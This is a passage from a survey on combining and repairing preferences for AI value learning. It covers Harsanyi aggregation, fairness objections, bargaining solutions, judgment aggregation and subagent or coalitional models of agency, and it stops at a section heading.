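*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) describes this as a very strong impossibility, and notes that Aanund Hylland later improved it.

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) used this theorem to argue that a system for coherent extrapolated volition might have to model people without the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom. But as a commenter explained, the theorem's continuity condition applies to the rule for combining preferences, not to anyone's attitude to risk. The theorem also doesn't apply if we fix the scales permanently in advance. Fixed scales keep the group's ranking stable when options disappear, but we have to justify them in some other way.

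In the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggested basing the scales on the amount of matter affected. He wouldn't accept a deal that gave a machine a whole star's worth of paperclips for every small happy creature he gained, even if he came out ahead. He didn't work out a method, and any method based on this idea would need a reason why its unit is fair, as range normalisation does.

### Groups that nearly respect unanimity

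A real aggregation procedure will be approximate, so a theorem that required perfect respect for unanimity would be of limited use. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that small violations do little damage. Suppose that whenever everyone likes x at least as much as y, the group's utility satisfies

W(x) ≥ W(y) − ε.

Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every option. For example, if the group's utility scale runs from 0 to 1 and the group never goes against a unanimous ranking by more than 0.1, its utility differs from some such weighted sum by at most 0.05. The converse also holds.

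In one of Nascimento's examples, two people have opposite preferences over three outcomes. One wants the first outcome as much as the other wants to avoid it, and neither cares which of the other two happens. Suppose the group gives the three outcomes utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. It violates unanimity by preferring the third outcome to the second, but only by 0.1. A weighted sum of the two people's utilities can give the outcomes 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, which are all within 0.05 of the group's utilities. If the group gave the second outcome 0 instead, the violation would be as large as the group's whole utility scale, and the bound would be uninformative.

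The theorem therefore also covers an AI system with some preferences of its own. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* warns that adding a term for equality to the system's utility function could lead the system to overrule everybody. Under Nascimento's result, a designer can limit this effect by keeping the extra term small.

Near-unanimity here means that when everyone shares a ranking, the group almost follows it. The condition applies only when everyone agrees, so if 99 people prefer x and one prefers y, the group may side with the one person. The theorem also requires the group's preferences to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly, so it doesn't cover a group with slightly cyclic preferences.

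### Fairness and the independence axiom

Harsanyi's conclusion depends on the group satisfying the independence axiom, which the economist Peter Diamond questioned in 1967. Suppose Ana and Bilal both want the only ticket to a concert, and the group is indifferent about who gets it. By independence, the group must also be indifferent between giving Ana the ticket and tossing a coin for it, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

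No weighted sum can agree with them. Suppose the friends have equal weights, and each gets a utility of 1 with the ticket and 0 without it. Giving the ticket to Ana then totals 1, and so does the toss, because each friend gets 0.5 on average.

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, show that preferring the toss breaks an even weaker condition. The group wants Bilal to get the ticket on heads if Ana gets it on tails, and Ana to get it on heads if Bilal gets it on tails. So the group can't decide who should get the ticket on heads without knowing who would have got it on tails, even though the coin can land only one way.

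Another objection to Harsanyi comes from people who care about equality. Suppose we can choose between a coin toss that gives tickets to both friends or neither and one that gives a ticket to just one of them. Each friend has an even chance of a ticket either way and may be indifferent between the tosses. The philosopher John Broome observed that someone who dislikes unequal results will prefer the first toss, because it treats both friends the same. But this preference violates unanimity at the step in the fruit example where Ann and Bob were both indifferent.

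Li and colleagues prove that these objections lead in opposite directions. Suppose each option gives every person some amount in every possible state of the world, such as heads or tails, and the group's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Suppose too that the group always prefers more for anyone in any state. We might then ask for two more things:

- If we replace the results in one state with results that the group prefers, the whole option gets better.
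- If we replace one person's prospects with prospects that the group ranks higher for that person, the whole option gets better.

Any ranking that meets both conditions orders options by the sum of separate values for each person in each state, so it can't favour a fair toss or an equal result. Someone who wants the group to care about fairness has to give up at least one condition. Li and colleagues would normally keep the condition about states, because heads and tails can't both happen and so can't affect each other. They therefore find the objection about equal results stronger than Diamond's.

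### Putting fairness into the outcomes

A common reply to Diamond is that he described the outcomes too coarsely. Bilal can complain that he never had a chance if we hand Ana the ticket, but not if she wins it in a fair toss. On this view, "Ana gets the ticket after a fair toss" and "Ana gets the ticket without one" are different outcomes, so the group can prefer one to the other without violating independence.

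This reply fits the example well. Suppose a neighbour chooses who gets the ticket, and we know she has a favourite but not who it is. As far as we know, each friend again has an even chance, but the procedure still seems unfair. So people seem to want a fair procedure from the toss, not just an even chance.

The new description creates other problems. To apply the axioms, the group has to rank strange options, such as the certainty that Ana wins a fair toss. We must also decide whose utility includes fairness. If Bilal cares about it, his utility can increase when there is a toss, and a weighted sum will include that increase. If neither friend cares but the group does, the group violates unanimity by preferring the toss. By Nascimento's theorem, this preference can be no stronger than the violation we allow.

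### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more radical answer in 2022, which he called geometric rationality. Instead of adding people's utilities, the group multiplies them. For each person we first work out the average utility of a lottery, and then take the geometric mean,

G = (E[u₁] × … × E[uₙ])^(1/n).

Handing Ana the ticket gives √(1 × 0) = 0, and so does handing it to Bilal. The toss gives √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so the group prefers the toss. This preference violates independence, as Garrabrant accepts. The geometric average still respects unanimity as long as everyone's average utility is above zero, because increasing any factor then increases the product.

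Multiplication also removes the need to compare units. If we double all of Ana's utilities, the geometric mean of every option increases by the same factor, so the order stays the same. The zero point still matters, so someone has to decide what counts as getting nothing.

A group like this has trouble keeping its agreements. Suppose Ana wins the toss. The geometric mean is now 0, and another toss would bring it back to 0.5. If the group considers only what can still happen, it will pay a small fee to toss again, and then again after the next result. To avoid this, it has to judge its whole plan before the first toss and then stick to it. Bradley's traveller could do this without acting against a preference, but the group would have to either refuse another toss that it currently prefers or judge every later choice by the situation before the first toss.

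### Bargaining and the available options

The same product appears in the mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Two people can choose any deal in a set, and if they fail to agree, they get a fallback. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are their utilities for the fallback. Suppose Ana and Bilal can divide 10 units of utility between them. If the fallback gives them nothing, each gets 5. If it gives Ana 4 and Bilal nothing, she gets 7 and he gets 3. The result rewards Ana for having less to lose if the talks fail, which may be realistic in a negotiation but is harder to defend as a way of combining people's values.

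Removing an unchosen deal doesn't change Nash's solution, provided the fallback stays the same. But the weights it implies depend on which deals are available. When the friends have 10 units to divide, Nash's deal splits them equally, which also maximises a sum with equal weights. Suppose instead that each unit Bilal gives up provides Ana with two, so that she can get up to 20 and he can still get up to 10. Nash's deal then gives her 10 and him 5. This deal maximises a weighted sum only if a unit for Bilal counts twice as much as a unit for Ana, so no single set of weights is consistent with both choices.

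Another well-known solution, from Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, depends more directly on the available deals because it gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. When the friends divide 10 units, each again gets 5. Suppose we remove every deal that gives Ana more than 5. The equal split is still available, but the most she could gain is now 5, while Bilal could still gain 10. The solution therefore changes to about 3.3 for Ana and 6.7 for Bilal, which is two-thirds of the most each could gain.

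*Rational Bargaining* (2026) shows that Nash's requirement about removing deals conflicts with the paper's other conditions. If that requirement is replaced with a weaker version, which both Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfy, the conditions lead to relative utilitarianism. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also supports relative utilitarianism, and lets the group's preferences depend on the menu of options. The group can then be coherent within each menu without having a single ranking that covers all menus.

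Yudkowsky gave a reason why this dependence might be fair. Suppose there is an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money and can pay to prevent an option as well as to bring one about. If an option the group wouldn't have chosen disappears, the people who were paying to prevent it can spend their money on something else, and the result may change.

Bargaining can also lead to an option that no weighted sum ranks strictly first. In an example from the comments on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one agent wants to turn at least 90 per cent of the universe into paperclips, and another wants to do the same with staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so both would prefer an AI system that gives each of them a 50 per cent chance. A system that maximised a weighted sum with equal weights would be indifferent between that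 lottery and making paperclips for certain. With unequal weights, it would give everything to the agent with more weight.

One proposed solution is to toss the coin first and then build a system with whichever goal wins. The system would satisfy the axioms, and both agents would get the chance they agreed on. A critic replied that the coin would choose the goal, so the system wouldn't represent the agents' joint preferences. The critic seems right, but the objection matters less if the agents need to reach only one agreement and can't reopen it afterwards.

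### When people disagree about the facts

So far, everyone has agreed about the probabilities. When they don't, even unanimity becomes a doubtful guide. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler illustrated this in 2004 with two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Suppose each gives winning a utility of 1, losing −3 and not fighting 0, and each is 80 per cent sure that he will win. Each expects

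0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2,

so both prefer to fight. But only one can win. If they agreed on the probabilities, at least one of them would have no more than an even chance and would expect −1 or worse. Their unanimity is spurious, because it exists only while they disagree about who is the better shot.

A group might combine beliefs and values separately, by averaging the probabilities and adding the utilities. The averaged probabilities give each man a 50 per cent chance of winning, so each man's expected utility is −1 and the group rejects the duel. This overrules the men's unanimous preference, though it seems sensible. Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that if a procedure combines beliefs and values separately, and keeps any probabilities that everyone shares, it can't always respect unanimity unless the group adopts one person's beliefs.

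Mongin later showed that the problem remains even if the group combines beliefs and values together. To see why, suppose Ana thinks the chance of sun is 90 per cent and Bilal thinks it is 30 per cent. If we add up their expected utilities with equal weights, each person's utility in sunny weather is multiplied by the probability they give to sun, so Ana's counts three times as much as Bilal's.

| Weather | Ana's utility counts | Bilal's utility counts | Ratio |
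| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 |
| Rain | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 to 7 |

The group would follow mostly Ana's tastes in the sun and mostly Bilal's in the rain, so it has no single utility function that applies in both. It could have one if the friends had the same beliefs or the same tastes, or if one of them had no weight. As Nascimento describes it, Mongin's result applies when people's beliefs and tastes differ enough that no person's can be written as a combination of the others'. A group that respects unanimity must then take both its beliefs and its tastes from individual dictators.

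Nascimento finds that the conclusion about beliefs is less robust. If everyone's tastes are nearly the same, a group can average its members' beliefs and still come close to a weighted sum of their expected utilities. This doesn't help much when people have very different values.

Gilboa and his co-authors instead limited the unanimity condition to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The group can then use a weighted average of people's beliefs and a weighted sum of their utilities, and it can reject the duel. The comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* suggest another solution. A capable AI system may have better probability estimates than anyone else, so it could respect the preferences people would have if they knew those estimates. This resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolation and depends on people being willing to replace their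 own beliefs with the system's.

### Weights that shift with the evidence

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, studied in 2017 what happens if a system respects people's different beliefs in full. He asked which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one person by that person's own beliefs without being worse for another. For two people, such a policy chooses its actions at every step to maximise

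w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h].

Here h is what the system has observed so far, Pᵢ(h) is the probability that person i gave to those observations, taking the system's actions into account, and the final factor is the utility that person i would now expect. Each person's initial weight wᵢ is therefore multiplied by how well they predicted the observations. Ana and Bilal's table already shows the result of one observation. If the sun comes out, Ana's weight becomes three times Bilal's, and if it rains, his becomes seven times hers.

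Both friends can have reason to agree to this in advance. Suppose they have one concert ticket, which Ana gets if it is sunny and Bilal gets if it rains. Ana thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of getting the ticket and Bilal thinks he has a 70 per cent chance, so both prefer this arrangement to a coin toss.

Small differences in prediction can add up. If Ana gives each day a 90 per cent chance of sun and Bilal gives it 80 per cent, then after 30 sunny days her weight relative to his is about 34 times what it was at the start. The system would favour her in later choices, including those unrelated to the weather.

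Critch's policy also has the same problem as the duel. The friends both expect to gain from their bet on the ticket only because their beliefs differ, and they can't both be right about the weather. If a system combines many people's values in this way, those who are good at predicting events will gradually gain influence over everyone's future, even though predicting well doesn't make their values more important.

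## Coherence for agents made of other agents

Harsanyi's theorem and the bargaining solutions assume that each person's preferences are already coherent. But we can also describe a person as a set of competing motives, and a firm or a state consists of people. An agent that is part of a larger agent is called a subagent, and the larger agent is called a superagent. Anyone who wants to make an agent's preferences coherent therefore has to specify which level they mean.

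Suppose Worsnip's academic has cyclic preferences because, for each pair of activities, the academic prefers the one that two of three motives rank higher. Each motive has a coherent ranking, so there is nothing to repair at that level. A repair at the level of the whole person has to go against two of the three motives on at least one pair of activities.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

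A group's judgments can be incoherent, just as its preferences can. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
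| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker's judgments are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the three premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The group can decide every question by majority vote and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and overrule a majority on at least one question.

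If the workers vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, they give up a pay rise that all three wanted to keep. This makes their judgments consistent, but it has a serious drawback, since it breaks the unanimity condition that Harsanyi's theorem depends on. If they vote only on the conclusion, they keep the rise but have no explanation that a majority accepts. They could also reject one of the premises, but the votes don't show which one to reject.

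List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more people has to judge two separate propositions and their conjunction. No procedure can turn every combination of consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent group judgment if it treats all members alike and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition.

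List and Pettit (2004) compare this theorem with results about preferences in a later paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The friends' cycle shows the connection most clearly. "The beach is better than the museum", "the museum is better than the hike" and "the hike is better than the beach" are three propositions. Any two of them are compatible, but transitivity rules out all three together. Majority voting can produce a contradiction whenever the questions include three or more propositions that conflict only as a set.

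Most groups decide things one at a time, which makes the conflict harder to notice. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party promises a tax cut in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Suppose the party has three members and could keep either promise without such cuts, but not both.

| | Cut taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Cut other spending? |
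| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |

If the party sticks to its earlier decisions, it has to cut other spending in September, although two of its three members oppose the cuts. If it had voted on the cuts first, it would have ruled them out, and it could then have kept only the promise it voted on next. The party would be consistent in every case, but its policy would depend on the order of the votes.

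### A committee in which everyone has a veto

A group can avoid contradictions by acting only when everyone agrees. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, studied such groups in *Why Subagents?*, using a committee that orders pizza. One member mainly wants pepperoni and the other mainly wants mushrooms. Either can veto any change. They might have these utilities:

| | Cheese only | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Both toppings |
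| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pepperoni lover | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom lover | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for any of the others, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. It won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, so it keeps whichever it has. Someone who saw only these trades would conclude that the committee was a single agent with incomplete preferences. Because every change needs unanimity, the preferences can't contain a cycle.

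The reverse also holds. If an agent has strict, transitive preferences over finitely many options, some committee with vetoes has exactly the same preferences. The smallest number of members that such a committee needs is the order dimension of the preferences. In symbols, it is the smallest k for which there are utility functions u₁, …, u_k such that

x ≻ y exactly when uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for every i.

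A complete strict ranking has order dimension 1, and the pizza committee's preferences have order dimension 2. The preferences of Bradley's traveller also have order dimension 2. The traveller prefers the safari with $50 to the plain safari but can't compare either with scuba diving. Both members of the traveller's committee prefer the safari with $50 to the plain safari, but one ranks diving first and the other ranks it last.

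More members are sometimes necessary. Suppose there are three toppings (pepperoni, mushroom and olive), and the agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the other's toppings and at least one more. The agent can't compare pepperoni alone with mushroom and olive together, so some member must rank pepperoni alone higher. The same is true of mushroom alone and olive alone. No member can rank two of the toppings this way, because anyone who ranks pepperoni alone above mushroom and olive also ranks it above mushroom alone, and so can't rank mushroom alone above pepperoni and olive. The committee therefore needs at least three members, and three are enough if each cares most about a different topping.

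The members of such a committee need not resemble any real parts of the agent. If Ana, Bilal and Chloe each had a veto, they would have no collective preferences. Two people with opposite rankings would also have none, so the order dimension is 2. An observer who inferred a committee from the group's behaviour could therefore get the number of members wrong and give them rankings that not all three people hold.

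Wentworth also uses committees to explain preferences that depend on the past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states. Nobody can move directly from one to the other, so the traveller needs no preference between them, and the apparent conflict disappears. As with any finer description of outcomes, anyone designing a repair procedure needs a reason to treat the two arrivals in New York as different.

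Markets depend on the past in a similar way. Past trades determine how wealthy each trader is, so a market can hold different investments at two times when prices are the same. The traders won't hand money back to restore the earlier distribution of wealth. Wentworth thinks this is why a market can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function.

### Contracts between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents*, he and David Lorell argue that members of a committee can gain by agreeing to use their vetoes less, and that this tends to make the committee's preferences complete.

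In their example, the two of them are the committee. David's utilities are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. John's are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy, so both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. The two vetoes block a route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni that would benefit them both.

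Suppose they start with one of the three pizzas, each equally likely, and then receive one offer to replace it. The offer is pepperoni with probability 3/5, and mushroom or anchovy with probability 1/5 each.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's average utility | John's average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2/15 | 8/15 | 5/15 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Both give up these vetoes | 1/15 | 11/15 | 3/15 | 2.13 | 2.53 |
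| John gives up his veto, and David gives his up with probability 1/3 | 1/15 | 9/15 | 5/15 | 2.27 | 2.27 |

If both give up their vetoes, David loses, because pepperoni replaces his anchovy too often. The last agreement solves this with a random draw when they sign. It leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and moves a probability of 1/15 from mushroom to pepperoni, so both gain.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when an agent prefers B to A but can't compare either of them with C. Bradley's traveller is an example. They argue that a random contract can then replace some of the chance of A with a chance of B without changing the chance of C. Members therefore have a reason to keep making contracts until no such trio remains. The options then fall into ranked groups, with no preferences inside a group, and a utility function can give each group a number.

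This shows why a committee might complete its preferences, but the result may have little to do with anyone's values. In the example, the random draw determines whether the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy or treats them as equal, and the odds of the draw depend on which pizzas strangers happen to offer. In larger cases, many contracts may benefit everyone, and the members have to bargain over them.

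The argument also works only if members think ahead when they sign a contract but not when they trade. Thornley replied that an agent who foresaw an offer of pepperoni could accept the anchovy first, without a contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or natural selection might do the planning for agents who can't look ahead, and their argument is stronger in such cases.

They also assume that the members agree about which offers are likely. If David expects many offers of pepperoni and John expects few, there may be no odds that suit them both, though they might be able to bet on the offers instead.

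One commenter doubted that members would always reach an agreement, because contracts cost money and people hide what they know. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a buyer and seller who each know only their own valuation may fail to trade even when both would gain. Hidden valuations are less of a problem for the pizza contract, because its odds depend on the offers and not on how strongly anyone likes anchovy. But members could still lie about their rankings or hold out for a better deal.

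Another objection concerns irreversible choices. Suppose John and David are dying on a desert island, and a boat arrives with room for one. A commenter thought that neither would agree to a contract under which only the other survived, and that they would probably fight. A coin toss seems better for each of them than a fight that might kill them both, so a contract could still help. But the loser would have nothing more to lose by breaking it. Members therefore need some way to enforce their contracts, which is an assumption of the argument.

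### Kulveit's case for a theory of hierarchical agency

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, thinks we lack a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents. He compares this with the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and philosophers knew something about conflict and cooperation but had no common way to describe it. Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two firms or two countries. Kulveit wants a comparable theory for relations between levels, such as those between a firm and its staff or a person and their motives.

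Kulveit counts something as an agent if describing it in terms of beliefs and desires is short and useful. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is shorter and more informative than a physical description of the cat. By this test, a corporation is usually an agent and a crowd in a shopping centre usually isn't. A superagent doesn't have to be more powerful than its members. His example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has only a little agency.

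In *Hierarchical Agency*, he sets out what a theory should provide:

- **The same type of object at every level.** If agents vote and the result is a contract, the theory has turned agents into something else and can't use the result as a member of a still larger agent.
- **Goals and beliefs.** The objects must represent what an agent is trying to do, as well as the actions it can take.
- **Different beliefs at different levels.** A corporation can have a different picture of the world from its employees.
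- **Goals about other levels.** A corporation may want its employees to be more loyal, for example.
- **Conflict between levels.** The theory should be able to describe a superagent that gains agency at its members' expense.

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit thinks social choice theory, which includes Arrow's theorem, describes how members influence a group but has no easy way to describe a group that wants to change its members. Market models include influence in both directions, because traders set prices and prices affect traders. But people in a firm also talk, advise each other and make private deals, and he doubts that bids and orders can represent all this. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a formalism for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, does not include goals.

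### Coherence by suppression

Kulveit's requirement about conflict matters because a whole can become coherent by suppressing its parts. His main example is a cult. Its members may approve of everything it does, and their utility functions may closely match its aims, but they seem to have lost some of their own agency.

None of the standards for combining preferences would detect this. Suppose Bilal and Chloe come to share Ana's utilities for the three outings. The majority cycle disappears, the friends are unanimous about every pair, and any positive weights give the same ranking. Their preferences would look the same whether Ana had persuaded them with good reasons or worn them down until they gave in. If someone had recorded their old preferences, measuring the distance to the new ones could show how much they had changed, but not why.

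The same thing can happen inside one person. Kulveit describes people with an "internal dictatorship", in which some motives control or suppress the rest. He would rather his own desires cooperate, so that each does better as part of him than it would by fighting the others. He thinks healthy families work like this, with members who can do more because they belong. He would eventually like a theory of what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents.

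Too little control from above is also a failure. Cancer is an example in which some of the parts stop cooperating with the body.

Kulveit applies this to AI systems that learn conflicting human wishes. Adults often discard childhood preferences they now consider foolish, and a system that became much more intelligent might discard some human values in the same way. He told Filan that he doesn't expect such a system to respect the weaker values by default. He thinks coherent extrapolated volition named this problem but didn't solve it, because the proposal has no equations.

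He has a related worry about institutions. Corporations and states now run mostly on human thought, so they have practical reasons to treat people well. If they moved more of their thinking to AI systems, they could continue as agents while the people in them lost bargaining power. This is speculation, but it shows that coherence at the top level can't be the only standard, because a corporation's goals might be just as consistent after the change as before.

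### When a group counts as one agent

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, responded with a small mathematical model. She wasn't fully convinced by the idea of a hierarchy, but she agreed that we need to know when a system of agents counts as a single agent. A good answer might also let an AI system treat each human as one agent, whatever goes on inside them.

In her model, an agent chooses a decision d from a set D. The world is in some state w from a set W, and a known process G turns the decision and the state into probabilities for the outcomes. The agent has intent if we can find beliefs and a utility function that make its decision the unique best one in D. Its beliefs about the world may depend on which decision it makes.

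To find out whether a group has collective intent, we apply the same test to the members' joint decision, treated as one decision. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Each player can have intent. For example, the first may want the two results to match but believe that the other will end up with tails if she picks heads, and with heads if she picks tails. She then does better by tossing, which gives her an even chance of a match.

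The pair has no collective intent. Tossing both coins gives each of the four possible results a probability of 1/4, so for any joint utility function its value is

¼[u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)].

An average can't be higher than every number in it, so at least one definite pair of choices is at least as good as the two tosses, and the tosses are never uniquely best. If both players pick heads, however, they have collective intent, because a joint utility function could assign 1 to that result and 0 to the others.

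This test separates being an agent from having members who are agents, but it can give strange results. Suppose Ana and Bilal toss a coin for a concert ticket because they think it is fair. If the outcomes record only who gets the ticket, the toss is an average of the two, and the pair counts as having no collective intent even though they carefully planned the toss together. At the individual level, the test is very easy to pass, because beliefs can depend on the decision in almost any way. Kosoy called the model extremely simplistic and thought a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

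Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, prefers the term "coalitional agency". He wants a scale-free theory, one that works the same way at every level. A hierarchical theory, by contrast, can describe three layers that do three different things, but then it can't describe a fourth. Coalitions suit a scale-free theory because they tend to contain smaller coalitions. For example, an alliance contains countries, and each country contains provinces.

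Even majority voting fails this requirement, because its result can depend on how the voters are grouped. If nine people vote directly, five can defeat four. But if they first vote in three groups of three and then cast one vote per group, the four can win by having two members in each of two groups. In the same way, an agent's combined preferences can depend on how we divide it into subagents.

### Composing agents by multiplying probabilities

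In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) present a scale-free way to combine agents, which they apply mainly to language models. They represent each agent as a probability distribution P over outcomes. The agent's utility for an outcome x is log P(x), so it favours outcomes to which it gives a high probability. Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose this utility because training adjusts language models to give a high log probability to the training text.

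Logarithmic pooling combines the members by multiplying their probabilities. If member i has weight βᵢ and the weights add up to 1, the whole has the distribution

P(x) = P₁(x)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as adding up the members' utilities with these weights and turning the total back into probabilities. A member gains from joining if its average utility is higher under the whole's distribution than under its own.

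Suppose a person has two motives with equal weight. Both favour the museum, but they differ on the beach and the hike. The last two rows of the table show the first motive split into two equal parts, which give back the original motive when pooled.

| | Museum | Beach | Hike | Average utility alone | Average utility in the whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First motive | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 | −0.51 |
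| Second motive | 80% | 1% | 19% | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| The whole | 90.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | | |
| Part A of the first motive | 80.7% | 19.2% | 0.1% | −0.50 | −0.61 |
| Part B of the first motive | 73.4% | 17.4% | 9.2% | −0.75 | −0.48 |

Both motives benefit, because the whole agent goes to the museum more often than either would alone. Lee and colleagues prove that whenever there are at least three outcomes, some choice of members makes this possible.

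With two outcomes, two members who disagree can't both gain. Suppose the outcomes are the beach and the museum. A member who gives the beach more than half the probability gains only if the whole gives it even more, and a member who gives it less than half gains only if the whole gives it even less. The whole's probability for the beach lies between the members' own, so it is lower than the keener member's and higher than the other's. The keener member therefore gains only if they gave the beach less than half, and the other gains only if they gave it more than half. These conditions can't both hold, because the keener member gave the beach the higher probability.

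Linear pooling averages the members' probabilities, which is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting them decide. It can't make every member gain, however many outcomes there are, because the weighted total of their utilities can't increase. This follows from the fact that an average of distributions is at least as uncertain as the distributions are on average. In the example, linear pooling would give the beach and the hike 10 per cent each, and each motive's average utility would fall to −0.81.

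The order in which we combine members doesn't matter under logarithmic pooling. If we replace the first motive with its two parts, the whole stays the same, so it doesn't depend on how we divide the agent into levels. But a gain at one level can hide a loss below it. In the table, the first motive benefits from joining the whole, while Part A loses, because it strongly dislikes the hike and the whole goes hiking almost 5 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that such losses can happen even when the motive strictly gains, which makes Kulveit's concern for the parts precise.

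Some sets of members are incompatible, meaning that no positive weights let all of them gain. But if a whole can be the product of members who all gain, so can any whole close enough to it, possibly with slightly different members.

These results depend on an unusual idea of gain. If the first motive acted alone and always chose the museum, its average utility would be −0.22, which is better than anything it gets by joining a coalition. Much of the benefit of a coalition therefore comes from being more decisive, which doesn't require a partner. The model also uses one distribution for what an agent expects and what it wants, so someone who fears rain and is almost sure it will rain would count as wanting rain. Lee and colleagues allow a more general welfare function, but their main theorems assume that it is log P.

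One of their applications fails as they state it. Training a language model to have a helpful persona can sometimes make an opposite persona easier to bring out. This is called the Waluigi effect, after the rival of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues conclude that if the helpful persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes, the opposed persona must also gain weight, provided it is the only opposed one and none of the remaining personas loses any. But the weights always add up to 1, so under these conditions the opposed persona would have to lose weight, which means the conditions can't all hold together. The more general inequality behind this result is sound, but it also allows the helpful persona's extra weight to come from other helpful personas.

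The model meets Kulveit's requirement that every level have the same type of object. It doesn't yet describe a superagent that wants to change its members, because it covers how the members combine at a single moment. The cult would easily pass the model's test, since members who have all adopted the same distribution lose nothing by joining.

### Objections to subagent models

Parts of an agent may not be agents themselves. A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* argued that the idea of a mind made of many agents is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and is of little use. Wentworth would bet that a full scan of a brain would reveal several processes pursuing different goals and negotiating with each other, but nobody has tested this.

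The mathematics can't settle the question either, because committees with different members can have the same preferences. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be written as the product of any number of different subagents, and they say that these subagents need not match anything researchers could find inside a model. A successful description in terms of subagents is therefore no evidence that the subagents exist, and a procedure that gave each of them a vote could be giving votes to things that exist only in the description.

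Groups and individuals may also differ in ways that matter for repair. Seeing the cycle gives Worsnip's academic a reason to change one of his preferences, but it doesn't give the three friends a reason to change theirs. If a group overrules Chloe, she may have a complaint about how it treated her, but it is much less clear that the academic's tiredness has one when he turns off the television. Someone could favor using the same mathematics for both cases and still think it is usually wrong to suppress a person but often right to suppress a motive.

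The committee may also change from one decision to the next. A reader of *Why Subagents?* suggested that only motives strong enough to block a particular decision count as members for that decision. Each human choice might then look like the work of a committee whose members have vetoes, even though no fixed committee explains all the choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list Wentworth's post among earlier criticisms of the view that utility functions represent human preferences well, but their own proposal for coherence within each context also raises a difficulty for fixed committees.

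Dev buys cake instead of fruit only when the cake is next to the till. A committee with one member who always wanted cake and another who always wanted fruit wouldn't explain why moving the cake changes his choice, because it would keep whatever Dev already had. We could make his choices consistent by adding the position of the cake to the description of each outcome, but this wouldn't determine which food a procedure should put in his basket. Dev may have no general ranking of cake and fruit, at any level, and still have a clear view about where he would like the shop to put the cake.

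## Ordering the steps and handling a changed set of options

Anyone who repairs and combines preferences has to decide whether to do one step first or both at once. Armstrong's early model repaired preferences first, whereas Goertzel's method did both steps together. Whether the order matters depends on the repair method and on which comparisons people have made.

### Least-squares repair before or after combining

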